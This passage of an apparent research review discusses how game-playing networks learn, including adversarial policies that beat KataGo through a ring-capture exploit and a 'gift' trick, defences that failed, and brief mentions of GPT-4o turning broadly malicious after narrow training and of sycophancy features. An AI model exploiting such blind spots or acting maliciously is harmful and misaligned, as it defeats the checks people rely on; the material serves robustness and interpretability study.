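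In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. A few moves later, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which loses three points by the usual piece values. White still stood better because the pawn on h6 weakened Black's king, and would have been losing if that pawn had not moved. In another puzzle, most players would continue attacking the king, but AlphaZero found that it could keep its advantage only by pulling the queen back and regrouping on the other side of the board. The grandmasters praised the ideas, and one called a move useful but "not natural".

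The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The changes were whole numbers, with 8 up, 2 down and 11 extra puzzles solved in total, so the usual calculation across 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which would normally still count as significant, but by a much smaller margin. The evidence is also limited because the 13 concepts came from only four people.

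The study also had no comparison group that looked at unrelated AlphaZero solutions between the two tests. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching phase may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They doubt that this explains much, because players at this level look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a player who has just seen a dozen AlphaZero solutions has also learned something about the kinds of moves AlphaZero chooses, and the scoring rewards choosing those moves. The result is good evidence that these players missed strong moves and could find more of them after studying examples, but weak evidence that they acquired 13 particular concepts. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

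Schut and colleagues note that their method finds only concepts that a sparse weighted sum can express, and that it assumes a single concept explains a plan, although a plan may combine several. The method also doesn't describe the vectors it finds. When the researchers tried to explain one by linking it to known concepts, they found connections to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which suggests that much of what is new lies in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas and when it applies them. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, so outside researchers cannot check the vectors directly.

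### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the stones stay where they are unless captured. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill lies in judging early which groups can survive.

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, with a few hand-made inputs and extra training targets to speed up training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary also started from random weights, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, so the attackers had to be able to run the network but didn't need to see its weights. Because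 a beginner loses every game to KataGo, the adversary first played early checkpoints without search, then moved on to stronger opponents as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary. This one exploited a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

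| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the version with the passing rule, and the last two are for the ordinary version. KataGo is already well above the best human players at 4,096 simulations. At ten million simulations, a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware, and KataGo still lost most of the games.

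The adversary loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which is substantial but far too little for general strength to explain its wins over KataGo. A Go expert among the researchers studied the adversary's games and then, without any computer help, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat anyone. Others used the same method to beat several more programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness is not peculiar to KataGo. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of Go games when the replica ran 800 simulations a move.

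KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and its estimate often drops only one move before the capture. To find where the error arises, the researchers compared the network's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. A later KataGo network, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the old one in much the same channels. These channels are a useful lead, but nobody intervened on them, so they may reflect the error without causing it.

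### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. Within months, the original adversary won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring, taking 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. One was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. KataGo's developer had suggested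 that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for whether a group is alive that fails for large groups.

| Defence | New attack | Attack's win rate | Defender's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (December 2023 network) | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in self-play (December 2023 network) | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in self-play (May 2024 network) | Larger, oblong ring | 56% | 65,536 |
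| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring with many exposed stones | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped. The long-ring attack in the fifth row won only 4% of games at 4,096 simulations, and the attacks generally took more computation than before. Training against a fixed attack worked well and took little computation. But none of the defences stopped new attacks, most of which were rings again. People find the variations subtle and equally easy to handle, but they were apparently different enough to the network that learning one gave little protection against the next.

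In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though the network's input marks which moves the rule forbids.

The transformer result weakens the idea that convolutions are the cause, though a transformer could also learn a local rule if the rule was never penalized in training games. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is the likely remaining cause.

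### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that plays itself faces only opponents that share its errors. Suppose the value output wrongly treats a ring as safe. The player who owns the ring doesn't defend it. The other player doesn't try to capture it, because the search gives few simulations to moves that the network predicts will fail. The ring survives to the end of the game, and the result reinforces the mistaken value. Training corrects an error only if some game exposes it. The random noise in self-play will occasionally push a game in the right direction, but capturing a ring takes a long sequence of moves that all look pointless until the end. An idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs only approximate that form, and they cover a tiny fraction of Go's positions.

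Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured how strongly the frequency of positions shapes what a network learns. Zipf's law describes collections in which a few items are very common and most are rare. If the items are sorted from most to least common, the frequency of the item at rank $n$ is roughly

$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ near 1 for the words in a language. In that case the tenth most common item appears a thousand times as often as the ten-thousandth. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs with small networks on Connect Four and three other board games, and found that the positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow this law with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0.

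A position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, mostly because of the way games branch. Human taste isn't a factor, since the programs saw no human games. If every position offers seven moves and players choose at random, there are 49 possible positions after two moves, each occurring in one game in 49. After four moves there are 2,401, each occurring in one game in 2,401. A position that ranks around 2,401st therefore has a frequency of about 1/2,401. Real rules and trained players smooth out the steps in frequency but leave the overall shape.

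Neumann and Gros then compared the value output with the true result of perfect play, which a conventional solver can compute for Connect Four. The error grew steadily with rank, so the networks judged common positions better than rare ones. This is surprising because the common positions come early in the game and are harder to solve. The time the solver needs falls exponentially as rank increases. The networks had learned the harder positions better because those positions came up more often. Larger networks were more accurate, but their error still grew with rank.

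In Oware and checkers, many games converge on a small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most common of all. Networks beyond a certain size played worse in these games. Neumann and Gros found that the larger networks improved on those frequent endings but lost accuracy on early positions that matter more. They also cite an experiment outside reinforcement learning, in which Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on scored positions from human chess games. The networks solved puzzles better when every distinct position counted equally in training than when common positions appeared as often as they do in real games.

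None of this work was done in Go. Neumann and Gros counted exact positions, but almost every position in the middle of a Go game is unique, so frequency can explain the rings only if what matters is how often a type of pattern appears. That is plausible, and it fits the chess puzzles that Leela's network failed. Sandmann and colleagues inferred that it failed them because such positions hardly ever arose in training.

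Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the arms race, a substantial share of KataGo's games involved rings, and it still failed on rings of a slightly different shape. The network seems to have learned the shapes it saw rather than what makes a ring vulnerable. Self-play rarely produced the pattern, and the network also generalised poorly from the examples it did get. Training against a varied population of opponents, which both research groups suggest, addresses the first problem, but it is unclear whether it would fix the second.

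### What "understanding" could mean here

McGrath and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned "anything like a human understanding of chess". The piece values and concepts they found suggest that it had. The Go results make the question harder, because a program can now surpass every human player yet fail at something an amateur learns quickly.

One argument that these programs understand their games is how they play in positions they have never seen. AlphaZero's bishop move works for a reason that a grandmaster can follow afterwards, and it depends on a detail (the pawn on h6) that reverses the assessment. Memorised patterns rarely produce moves like that. People have blind spots too. The grandmasters missed three quarters of their puzzles at first, and they still missed more than half of the new ones after studying the solutions. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals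 trained with it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their work. A flaw that stayed hidden for that long is little evidence of how the program handles ordinary play.

The opposing argument is that the ring tests a basic rule rather than subtle judgement. The rule of capture is the first thing a beginner learns, and it applies to rings as to any other group. KataGo's search even has the rule built in. If a human player could read out brilliant sequences but was certain of victory one move before losing a huge group, we would suspect that the brilliance rested on something other than a grasp of capture. The retraining results strengthen this suspicion, because if the network had merely lacked experience with rings, a few examples should have been enough to correct the error.

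The two sides disagree about which cases count. KataGo understands the safety of groups better than any human if understanding a concept means judging it well in the positions that arise, but not if it means judging it well wherever the concept applies. The second standard seems fairer for a concept with an exact definition, such as capture, because people hold beginners to it. It is much harder to apply to king safety or to Schut and colleagues' unnamed concepts, because nobody can say independently of AlphaZero which positions they cover.

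The question is also worth asking about one concept at a time, since a program may not be equally good at all of them. A chess network could understand material well and have gaps elsewhere, and we couldn't tell either from its average strength. The evidence also comes from particular games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and Schut and colleagues studied only chess.

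## Starting from human data compared with starting from nothing

Researchers have compared the two approaches most directly in Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began by imitating human players and then improved through self-play. Developers train language models in the same order, with imitation first and reinforcement learning second. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and became stronger than AlphaGo. In some other games, starting from nothing has worked badly or produced a player that humans cannot cooperate with.

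### AlphaGo's two stages

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network chose the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network from another group.

They then copied its weights into a second network of the same design and improved the copy through self-play. In each game it faced a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to a single opponent. The weights, written $\rho$, changed after the game according to

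$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a \mid s)}{\partial \rho}\, z$$

Here $p_\rho(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to its move $a$ in position $s$, and $z$ is +1 if that player won and −1 if that player lost. A win makes every move the player made more likely, including the bad ones, and a loss makes every move less likely. Good moves become more likely only on average, over many games. AlphaZero has an advantage here because its search supplies a separate training target for each move.

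The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network it had started from, a gap of about 240 Elo points. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations a move.

Inside AlphaGo's tree search, however, the human-trained policy worked better than the stronger self-play policy. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Variety helps a search because it can check several candidates and discard the poor ones. The program that played the matches therefore still used the human-trained policy to suggest moves.

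AlphaGo learned to judge positions from self-play games. When the researchers first trained its value network on the results of human games, the average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones, which means the network had largely memorised who won. The 30 million human positions came from only about 160,000 games, according to Plaat, and all the positions in a game share one result, so they provided plenty of examples of sensible moves but too few independent results. The researchers then had the self-play network generate 30 million positions, each from a separate game. Trained on these, the value network had errors of 0.226 and 0.234, so it judged new positions almost as well as familiar ones.

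### AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on human moves

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, and DeepMind also compared it with a network of similar design that had learned from human games alone. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on how such programs work, goes through the comparison:

| After 70 hours of training | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play from random weights |
|---|---|---|
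| Playing strength | Levelled out after about 40 hours | More than 500 Elo points higher |
| Agreement with strong human players' moves | About 53% | About 49% |
| Average squared error in predicting who won | About 0.21 | About 0.18 |

A gap of 500 Elo points means that the stronger side should score about 95%. The human-trained network learned faster at first. It also predicted results better for about the first 15 hours, until the self-play network overtook it. The human-trained network agreed with human players more often throughout, which the book attributes to AlphaGo Zero coming to reject inferior human moves.

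That explanation is probably right, but the 49% match rate is as notable as the four-point gap. A Go position has around 250 legal moves on average, so a random guess would match the human's choice less than once in a hundred positions. A network that had never seen a human game chose the expert's move about half the time. Much of how strong players play Go seems to follow from the rules of the game, and self-play rediscovers it.

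Greater strength also does not always reduce agreement with people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports adding tree search to networks trained to imitate human players in chess and Go. The search made the networks stronger and also better at predicting human moves. With some settings, a network with search won more than 90% of games against the same network without it and still predicted human moves better. An imitation network makes some blunders that the people it imitates would notice, and a little look-ahead removes them. AlphaGo Zero had improved well beyond removing such blunders, and it played moves that the players in the test set would not have found.

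The two networks also differed in more than their starting point. The human-trained network learned from a fixed collection of human moves, while AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search, which grew stronger during training and could produce unlimited new games. The result shows that self-play eventually beats imitation, but it provides little evidence about what happens when self-play follows imitation. *Neural Networks for Chess* raises that question for chess but doesn't answer it.

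### Does the human start still matter at the top?

Master, a later version of AlphaGo that defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, provides a better test of the starting point. According to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), all the versions before Zero learned from human games first. After three days of self-play, Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it also outperformed Master.

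People often cite the 100–0 score as proof that human knowledge holds a program back. The ratings that DeepMind published suggest a different reading:

| Program | Start | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Human games | 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | Over 5,000 |

Master also began from human games, and it was already some 1,100 points above the version that played Lee Sedol. Most of the improvement from that version to Zero therefore came without giving up the human start. The remaining gap of about 200 points would give Zero an expected score of about 76% against Master, and the human games may not explain even that, because Zero also dropped hand-made input features and the fast random games that earlier versions used to help evaluate positions. At this level the starting point seems to have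 made a modest difference at most.

The starting point may have mattered more for training time. Plaat notes that Zero overtook the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours, although that version had trained for several months, and he credits the order in which self-play presents its examples. A beginner plays another beginner, so the early games are easy to learn from, and they get harder only as the network improves. A network that starts with expert games has to jump to human level in one step. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two programs can't show whether it is right, because Zero also had a better training method. In the controlled comparison, the network that began with expert games learned faster at first.

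### Human vocabulary in two Go networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, examined the internal representations of two Go networks. One had learned to imitate the moves of 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by self-play in the style of AlphaGo Zero.

Tomlin and colleagues used people's comments on games instead of writing formulas for concepts. They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, a website where volunteers commented move by move on games that players submitted. They took the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activations on a position, whether the comment on it would mention a given term. They used 60 ordinary words as controls.

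The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
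| Ko | Repeating sequence of captures | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space that a group surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Move that demands an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Across all the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. In both networks, the probes found simple patterns, such as walls of stones, most easily in early layers and the commentators' terms most easily in later ones. The self-play network scored slightly higher on most terms, although it had never trained on human moves.

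The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks that both routes lead to the same concepts. Some words are easier to predict than others from any reasonable description of the board. Commentators mention joseki mostly while the corners are filling up, and they often don't mention an eye because both players can see it. Such differences between words would raise and lower both networks' scores together, whatever the networks had learned. One control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, about as well as joseki. The terms were much easier to predict from the imitation network than from a random network of the same design, so training did add something.

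The self-play network's small advantage is also hard to interpret. Its input includes earlier positions, which helps with ko, and the two networks have different architectures and are far apart in strength. As with McGrath and colleagues' probes, the evidence is only correlational. ELF OpenGo also lost to the ring attack, so a network can encode the commentators' word for an eye about as well as any and still misjudge whether a large group will live.

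### Games where random play earns nothing

In Go, even two random players finish the game and produce a winner, so learning can start. Many tasks do not offer that.

Starting from human data seems more useful in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time. Beginners must carry out long chains of actions before anything they do affects the result, and a player acting at random almost never completes one. DeepMind's AlphaStar, described by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues in 2019, first learned to imitate human replays and then trained against a league of other agents. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

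The team also ran ablations, which are training runs with one ingredient removed. Agents trained without human data ended up far weaker. Starting from human-trained weights recovered only part of the difference, and reaching full strength also required human data during reinforcement learning. In that stage, the team penalised agents for moving too far from the imitation policy and rewarded them for following the opening strategies of sampled human games. In StarCraft, human data therefore kept steering the agents towards strategies that they would have been unlikely to discover, or might have abandoned before learning to carry them out well.

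An experiment in Minecraft had a similar result. In 2022 OpenAI's Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a network on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, an approach they called Video PreTraining. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and requires a long series of intermediate tools. The pretrained network learned to make one in some of its games. Reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward, because random key presses seldom collect even the wood needed for the first tool.

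A year later, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their system DreamerV3 had collected diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model, so it learns much more from each real attempt. The result shows that collecting diamonds does not require human examples, but it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. DreamerV3 only had to find a diamond, while OpenAI's network had to make a pickaxe from several. DreamerV3 could also craft an item with one action, while OpenAI's network had to move a mouse around the crafting menu as a person does, and Hafner's team made blocks faster to break. Both systems received rewards for the intermediate steps.

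The 2022 failure to learn from random weights therefore depended on the learning method and the details of the task. Human data mattered because it brought the agent to situations it could learn from, and a method that explores more efficiently or an easier set of actions can partly substitute for it.

### Games with partners

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program doesn't need its opponent to understand its moves. A strong Go move is still strong even if the opponent finds it strange. But when success depends on other players' cooperation, the program does need them to understand its moves.

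Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Agents that train together in self-play can settle on a private code, in which a hint about red cards might mean "throw away your oldest card". The code works very well, but only between agents that share it. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues showed that agents with near-perfect scores in self-play did badly even with agents from separate runs of the same training method. They proposed Other-Play, a form of self-play that shuffles arbitrary labels such as the colours between partners during training, so that a code built on those labels stops working. Agents trained this way cooperated better with one another and with people.

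Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between seven European powers, has the same problem in a less obvious form. In the version without conversation, players signal their intentions through their moves. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent for this version from scratch. Their method had reached superhuman play in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game the agent's style was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human data. They concluded that self-play alone might not be enough. The following year they added a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people, and the resulting agents did better than almost all the human players in a 200-game tournament.

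The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the title of *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. If the agent gives move $a$ the probability $\pi_a$ and the human-trained policy gives it $p_a$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_a \pi_a \log \frac{\pi_a}{p_a}$$

The penalty is zero when the agent's move probabilities match those of human players, and it grows quickly when the agent favours a move that people would almost never play. The agent can still choose among the moves people might make, and it has an incentive to choose the best of them.

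More training from scratch would not have solved the problem in either game. Several conventions can work equally well, as with driving on the left or the right, and an agent can't learn from the score which one its future partners use. It has to get that information from people or be trained with a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions.

### A chess network that learned from an engine

In some cases, the range of the training examples matters more than their origin. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess transformers by supervised learning on an engine's evaluations, so the models learned neither by self-play nor by copying human moves. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested the largest version, which has 270 million parameters (weights). They put its rating at 2750 in standard chess without search, but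 close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start. The usual strategic ideas still apply in Chess960, but memorised openings do not.

Lomasov and colleagues had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight on a secure advanced square (an outpost). The researchers trained three kinds of probe on 1,500 positions from standard chess and tested them on the Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell in every case, with one method dropping from 83.6% to 72.4% on knight outposts. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding.

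The collapse in playing strength is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion than the probe results are. The abstract says the probes' accuracy dropped by 10–20%, but the full results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points, averaging 7 or 8. Any probe may lose some accuracy on positions unlike those it was trained on, even if the network represents the concept in both. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions often did worse still, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the network finds such positions harder to parse. But with 40 examples of each concept, a lack of training data could explain the result just as well.

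They also found that concepts could be read most accurately from the early layers, at 70–85%, and that accuracy fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the late layers as "alien". Some of Stockfish's concepts also faded in AlphaZero's later blocks. But this network learned from engine evaluations and never trained by reinforcement learning, so fading concepts in late layers are not evidence that self-play has moved a network away from human ideas.

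### Does what a network learned from people survive self-play?

AlphaGo provides an almost ideal pair of networks for this question. The first learned from human games, and the second began as an exact copy of it, so any difference between them comes from self-play. DeepMind's published comparison covers only how they play. The self-play network was stronger by itself and concentrated on fewer moves. It may have kept everything it learned from people and just become more decisive, or much of its underlying computation may have changed.

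In Video PreTraining, Baker and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would destroy skills the network had learned from the videos before those skills could earn any reward. They therefore penalised the network for moving away from its pretrained policy, as the AlphaStar team had done. Without the penalty, the agent progressed less far, which suggests that further training can erode human-taught behaviour that is not yet useful for the reward. This is only evidence about behaviour, however, and the penalty was partly responsible for the human habits that persisted in these two systems.

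None of the studies described here traces a mechanism learned from human data through later self-play. The studies of AlphaStar, Minecraft, Hanabi and Diplomacy measure results in play. Tomlin and colleagues and Lomasov and colleagues look inside networks, but none of their networks went from human data to self-play. The first group compared two networks whose training had nothing in common, and the second studied one trained without reinforcement learning.

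Such a test would need more than a probe on the final network. AlphaGo Zero matched half of the experts' moves without having seen any, and ELF OpenGo encoded the commentators' terms as well as the imitation network did. If AlphaGo's self-play network encoded "atari", it might have kept the concept from its human-trained weights, or it might have lost it and learned it again. Researchers would have to train a probe on the network before self-play and apply it unchanged to checkpoints during self-play. If the probe kept working, and changing the activations along the same direction still changed the chosen move in the same way, the original mechanism would probably have survived. If the old probe failed but a newly trained one succeeded, self-play would have changed how the network stores the concept, and researchers would need to study the weights more closely to tell whether the original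 mechanism had been modified or replaced.

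## What reinforcement learning changes in a pretrained language model

Like AlphaGo, language models are trained first on human data and then with reinforcement learning, but researchers have much better access to them at both stages. Several developers release the base model, which has had only pretraining, alongside the post-trained version. Researchers can also pretrain small models themselves, which lets them control the data a model sees before reinforcement learning. From studying these models, they have learned a lot about how behaviour changes but much less about how the mechanisms behind it change.

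### Reuse, modification and replacement

A mechanism is a part of a network's computation that does an identifiable job, such as the attention head in Leela's network that carries information from a future move to the present one. Suppose researchers have found a group of attention heads in a base model that handles carrying in multiplication, and a developer then trains the model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. There are three possible outcomes:

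- **Reuse:** the same heads still do the carrying, in the same way.
- **Modification:** the same heads still do the carrying, but training has changed how they do it.
- **Replacement:** other parts of the network now do the carrying, and the old heads no longer matter for it.

Two interventions on the trained model can tell these apart. One switches the heads off by replacing their output with its average over many inputs. The other restores the weights that the heads had before reinforcement learning and leaves the rest of the trained model alone. If the trained model solves 90% of multiplication problems, the results might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

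| Outcome | Solved with the heads off | Solved with the heads' old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 15% | 90% |
| Modification | 15% | 55% |
| Replacement | 90% | 90% |

If the model needs the heads but does just as well with their old weights, this is a sign that training has reused them. If it needs the heads and does worse with the old weights, training has modified them. If it no longer needs the heads, something else has replaced them, though confirming this requires finding the parts that now do the job.

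Both interventions can mislead. The heads may look unimportant because other parts of the model take over when they are switched off, so researchers should also switch them off in the base model and check that carrying fails there. Restoring the old weights may hurt performance even if the heads still do the same job, because the layers that read their output may now need it in a different form.

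The answer also depends on how much of the computation counts as the mechanism. Reinforcement learning might combine existing heads into a procedure that the base model never carried out. Each head would then pass the test for reuse, even though the procedure as a whole is new.

### When a feature stays readable but stops mattering

Suppose a language model was pretrained on many chess games. In the base model, a probe detects with 90% accuracy whether the opponent's queen can be captured, and shifting the activations against the probe's direction lowers the probability of the capture from 70% to 20%. After reinforcement learning, the probe is still 90% accurate, but the same shift lowers the probability only from 85% to 83%.

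The network still encodes the concept along this direction but hardly uses it to choose a move. Another mechanism has probably taken over that job, so this counts as replacement even if a probe can still detect the concept accurately. The feature could persist because gradient descent changes weights to raise the reward, which creates no pressure to remove a feature that does no harm. The model may also still need the feature for another task, such as continuing a written commentary on a game. The same feature can therefore count as reused for commentary and replaced for choosing moves.

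Before concluding that training replaced a mechanism, researchers would have to rule out a second copy of the information and use a new probe to check whether the concept had only moved to a different direction. If it had moved but the same heads still computed it, training would have modified the mechanism.

The most common evidence about post-trained language models is that features from pretraining can still be read from them. This would be true under either reuse or this kind of replacement.

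### Features shared by base and post-trained models

Much of that evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn a dictionary of directions, or features, and rebuild each set of activations from a few of them:

$$\mathbf{z} \approx \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_m\mathbf{d}_m$$

The features $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the constant $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every input. The numbers $f_i$ give the strength of each feature on a particular input, and nearly all of them are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, much as McGrath and colleagues coloured chessboards to interpret their factors.

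Marks and colleagues conclude, citing three studies from 2024 and Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, that a dictionary fitted to a base model typically describes the post-trained model well too. This is good evidence that most features survive post-training, because the dictionary should fit badly if the network's representations had been rebuilt. But the fit is an average over many inputs and features, so it is weak evidence about any particular skill. For example, a dictionary that accounted for 90% of the variation in the base model's activations and 88% in the post-trained model's would count as transferring well, even though a new mechanism could account for the two-point difference.

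There is stronger evidence about character traits. Post-training teaches a language model to write the replies of an AI assistant, and Marks and colleagues argue that the model represents this assistant with the features it uses for other characters in its training text. Several of the studies they cite include interventions:

- In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active on text in which people show those traits. Adding one of these features to the activations made the assistant behave accordingly.
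- In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training on bad examples. One feature controlled this behaviour more strongly than any other, and it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.
- Christina Lu and colleagues, also in 2025, found a direction in the activations that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

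These results come close to meeting the test for reuse, because the old features still change what the post-trained model does. But the results concern what kind of character the model writes. A model might take its assistant's manner from pretraining and still learn a new way of proving theorems through reinforcement learning.

Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models also contain representations that did not come from pretraining. They warn that if features from pretraining are easier to interpret than features that emerge later, researchers will mostly find the pretraining features, which is a streetlight effect. Three of the four sources on dictionaries predate 2025, when post-training began to account for a growing share of capability gains, so the transfer they found may not hold for models with much more reinforcement learning.

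In one of their experiments, Marks and colleagues found that post-training affects more than the assistant's replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had the model continue the user's text. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

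### How reinforcement learning settles on a style of answer

Developers usually keep their pretraining data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a post-trained model's behaviour already appeared in that data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format. Two sets had solutions written as code, in different styles, and the third had solutions in ordinary English.

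The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Almost at once, the model began writing nearly all its solutions in a single format. In the main experiment with the small model, this happened during the first pass through the problems and coincided with the largest gain in accuracy.

The winning format was usually the one in which the model had been most accurate, but there were exceptions. In one run, 62% of the model's solutions were initially in one code format and 28% in another, and the less common format won. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common format in the pretraining data, the starting proportions were similar, but that format won, even though the model was more accurate in the other. The final accuracy was lower than in the first run. Reinforcement learning can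 lock in a preference, as it did when AlphaZero chose between two equally good replies to the Ruy Lopez, but in this case the preference was for the worse format.

Models of different sizes also settled on different formats. The small model mostly chose one of the code formats, whereas the larger model, trained on the same mixture, preferred solutions in English. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model was better at solving problems in words, while the small one relied on simpler and more predictable code.

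Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy within a single format. It helped even a small model that had seen only one set of code solutions, and the model's programs followed the conventions of that set more and more closely, down to the type of quotation mark. Reuse of existing mechanisms is the simplest explanation for these changes in behaviour, because choosing among known formats requires no new mechanism, but Zhao and colleagues did not look inside the networks.

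### Chess models from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Mathematics makes it hard to judge the individual steps of a model's reasoning. In chess, an engine can judge every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore took small language models through all the usual stages of training, with chess moves in place of words:

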